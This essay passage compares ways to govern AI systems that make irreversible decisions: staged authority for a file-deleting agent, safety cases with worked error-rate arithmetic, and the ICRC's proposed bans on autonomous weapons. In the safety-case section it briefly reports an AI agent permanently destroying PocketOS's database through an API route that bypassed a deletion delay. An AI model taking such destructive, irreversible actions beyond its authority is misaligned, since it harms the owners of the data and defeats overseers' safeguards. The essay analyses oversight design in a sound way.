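Supporters of staged authority think that "deploy or don't deploy" is the wrong choice. An institution can give a system a little authority, see how it performs, and then decide whether to give it more. For a software agent that tidies a company's files, the stages might be:

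| Stage | What the agent may do | What the company can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Propose deletions for a person to approve | How many proposals are wrong |
| Reversible action | Move files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days | How many files people restore |
| Limited irreversible action | Permanently delete minor files | How many losses people discover |
| Wider irreversible action | Permanently delete any file within its job | The same, for more important files |

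The reversible stage is especially useful because mistakes can be undone, so a company could observe 30,000 deletions with little harm. It should also check a random sample of the files in the bin, because people won't notice every mistake.

Engineers can make many decisions reversible by redesigning the action. A platform can hide a post instead of deleting it, and a bank can hold a payment overnight. Requiring confirmation gives a person a chance to stop an action, and a backup lets someone undo it. In triage, a hospital could let software move patients up the queue but never down. The software then couldn't directly under-triage anyone, though too many upgrades would delay other patients.

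A longer delay before deletions become permanent gives people more time to catch mistakes. If they notice half of the remaining wrong deletions each day, a quarter of all wrong deletions will become permanent with a 48-hour delay, but less than 1% with a week's delay. In practice, how quickly people notice depends on what was deleted. Staff will notice a missing customer list within hours, but perhaps not a missing tax record until the following spring.

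The main weakness of staged authority is that evidence from one stage may not apply to the next. Thirty thousand correct decisions about old drafts are weak evidence of how an agent will handle customer databases. During the advice stage, the results also depend on the person who approves each proposal, so the company should record what the agent would have done alone. Automation bias can also lead that person to defer to the agent, giving it more authority than an advisory role is meant to have.

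An institution should also be able to reduce a system's authority after deployment. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. The trigger for such a rule needs careful choice. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and one harmful error per 100,000, a rule that reduces its authority after any harmful error will apply about every ten days, even if that error rate is acceptable. An institution could instead investigate every grave error and reduce the system's authority only if the error reveals a new kind of fault or the overall rate rises. It should write this rule down before deployment, so that nobody is defending an error while deciding what the rule should be.

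Some decisions must be made too quickly for this approach. A navy cannot delay a missile interception overnight, and even asking for confirmation may use up the only seconds available. No design can make the decision reversible once the ship fires, but the navy can still limit where and when the automatic mode is on, for example by keeping it off while friendly jets are returning.

### Safety cases

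A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its supporters accept that no single test will establish a very low error rate, so they try to combine several kinds of evidence. Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with a test, a design argument or monitoring data. They also state the assumptions that connect the claims.

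For an agent that works near a live database, the main claim might be that it permanently destroys data in fewer than one session in 100,000. The case could rest on four smaller claims:

1. The agent makes an unauthorised deletion in at most one session in 500. The evidence is a test.
2. The hosting service delays every deletion, whichever route the command takes. The evidence is a design review.
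3. Staff fail to notice and cancel at most one wrong deletion in 200 before the delay ends. The evidence is a series of drills.
4. The company would quickly notice if either rate rose. The evidence is a trial of its monitoring.

Multiplying 1/500 by 1/200 gives 1/100,000. Testing that rate directly would take about 300,000 error-free sessions, whereas testing the two original rates separately would take about 1,500 error-free sessions and 600 successful drills.

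The saving depends on the design argument being right. Let d be the probability that it is wrong:

expected error rate = (1 − d) × rate if the argument holds + d × rate if it fails

Suppose there is a 2% chance that some route bypasses the delay, so that every unauthorised deletion becomes permanent. The expected rate is then 0.98/100,000 + 0.02/500, or about one in 20,000, which is five times the rate if no such route exists. Better results in the staff drills would barely help, because even if staff cancelled every delayed deletion, the expected rate would still be one in 25,000, so the company should look for a bypass. PocketOS lost its database through such a route, because Railway's API lacked the delay that its dashboard had.

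Doubts about individual claims add up. If a case depends on 20 claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt. If two arguments each support the whole conclusion and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1% if their flaws are unrelated, but up to 10% if they share an assumption. Engineers can put a prior confidence into conservative Bayesian inference, but they can't use the calculation to check whether that confidence was justified.

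The best-known criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe will mostly find evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, treated the work largely as paperwork, and missed serious dangers. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

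Supporters reply that a written argument gives critics something specific to attack. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focus them on the risks, and call them "risk cases". Some newer methods require the developer to list possible objections to each claim and answer them. A reviewer who doubted the claim about delayed deletions could have deleted a test volume through Railway's API and learned within minutes that the claim was false.

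This reply is convincing if the reviewers are independent, have access to the system and can stop the deployment. If the developer chooses them and can ignore their findings, a safety case may be worse than a plain statement that nobody knows the error rate, because readers can mistake it for proof.

### Decisions that machines should not make

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons regardless of what their makers can show in tests. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, area, duration and scale of use.

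The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (ICRC, August 2026) proposed treaty wording that would ban systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and restrict the remaining systems to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object than a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and only civilians by the afternoon.

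Part of the ICRC's reasoning is that it would be extremely hard for a machine to recognise that a soldier is surrendering or wounded, because the signs depend heavily on context and can change quickly. This ability would also be hard to test, since showing that a weapon misses fewer than one surrender in 1,000 would take about 3,000 realistic cases of surrender without a miss. The working paper also warns that police might adopt such weapons, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

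Better technology might overcome the objection about recognition, but the ICRC also raises an ethical objection that no test result can resolve. According to its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, delegating life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes the moral agency of the users and the dignity of the people attacked. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

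Governments have not agreed to such a ban. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, met in Geneva in November 2026, and the ICRC urged them to start negotiating binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Since the conference decides by consensus, the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026), so the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). Some negotiators told NPR that this was better than nothing, but many humanitarian groups had hoped for far more.

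Even the ICRC's full proposal would not cover several of the errors that matter most here. Shabibi notes that the UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, so it excludes Maven. A Patriot in automatic mode targets missiles, which are military by nature, so the ban on targeting people would not have covered its attacks on the two jets in 2003. Limits on where and when crews could use that mode might have helped.

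People usually object that refusing to act also leads to deaths. David Deptula, who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that strict rules made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. Nobody can know, and the story isn't direct evidence for autonomous weapons because those rules restricted human commanders. In the same article, the retired general Houston Cantwell recalls deciding not to bomb a town from which fighters were shooting at an American convoy. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Waiting may have saved civilians there and done little harm, but commanders can't count on a gunship arriving.

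The objection is stronger when it concerns the machine's accuracy. Suppose that soldiers at checkpoints wrongly kill 20 civilians a year, and that autonomous weapons would kill ten in the same situations. A ban would then result in ten more deaths a year. The ICRC would question the premise, since it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk of breaking the law. Cheap weapons could also lead an army to guard five times as many checkpoints, which would raise the deaths to 50. But if neither problem arose, anyone who still supported the ban would have to accept ten more deaths a year so that humans keep making the decision.

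The harm from refusing to deploy a system also depends on who would decide instead. A hospital that rejects a triage system may still have a nurse to assess patients, but a patient who writes to a chatbot at night because no clinic will answer may have only their own guess.

### Where the four policies disagree

The disagreements are partly about facts, which better evidence could settle, and partly about values, which it couldn't.

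| Policy | Disputed facts | Disputed values |
|---|---|---|
| Outperform people | Does the AI make fewer errors on the same cases, and will people use it to make more decisions? | Does only the total harm matter, or also who suffers it? |
| Staged authority | Does good performance on reversible decisions carry over to irreversible ones? | Who should bear the errors that occur while the evidence accumulates? |
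| Safety case | How likely is a hidden flaw to defeat several safeguards at once? | How much doubt may an institution accept on other people's behalf? |
| Refusal | Could a machine reliably recognise surrender, and would other armies obey a ban? | Does a machine's choice to kill wrong the victim even if fewer people die? |

Suppose a trial showed that an autonomous weapon halved wrongful deaths without any increase in its use. Someone who counts only deaths should then support it, but should withdraw that support if attacks later rose tenfold. Someone who believes a machine must never choose whom to kill would have no reason to change their mind in either case.
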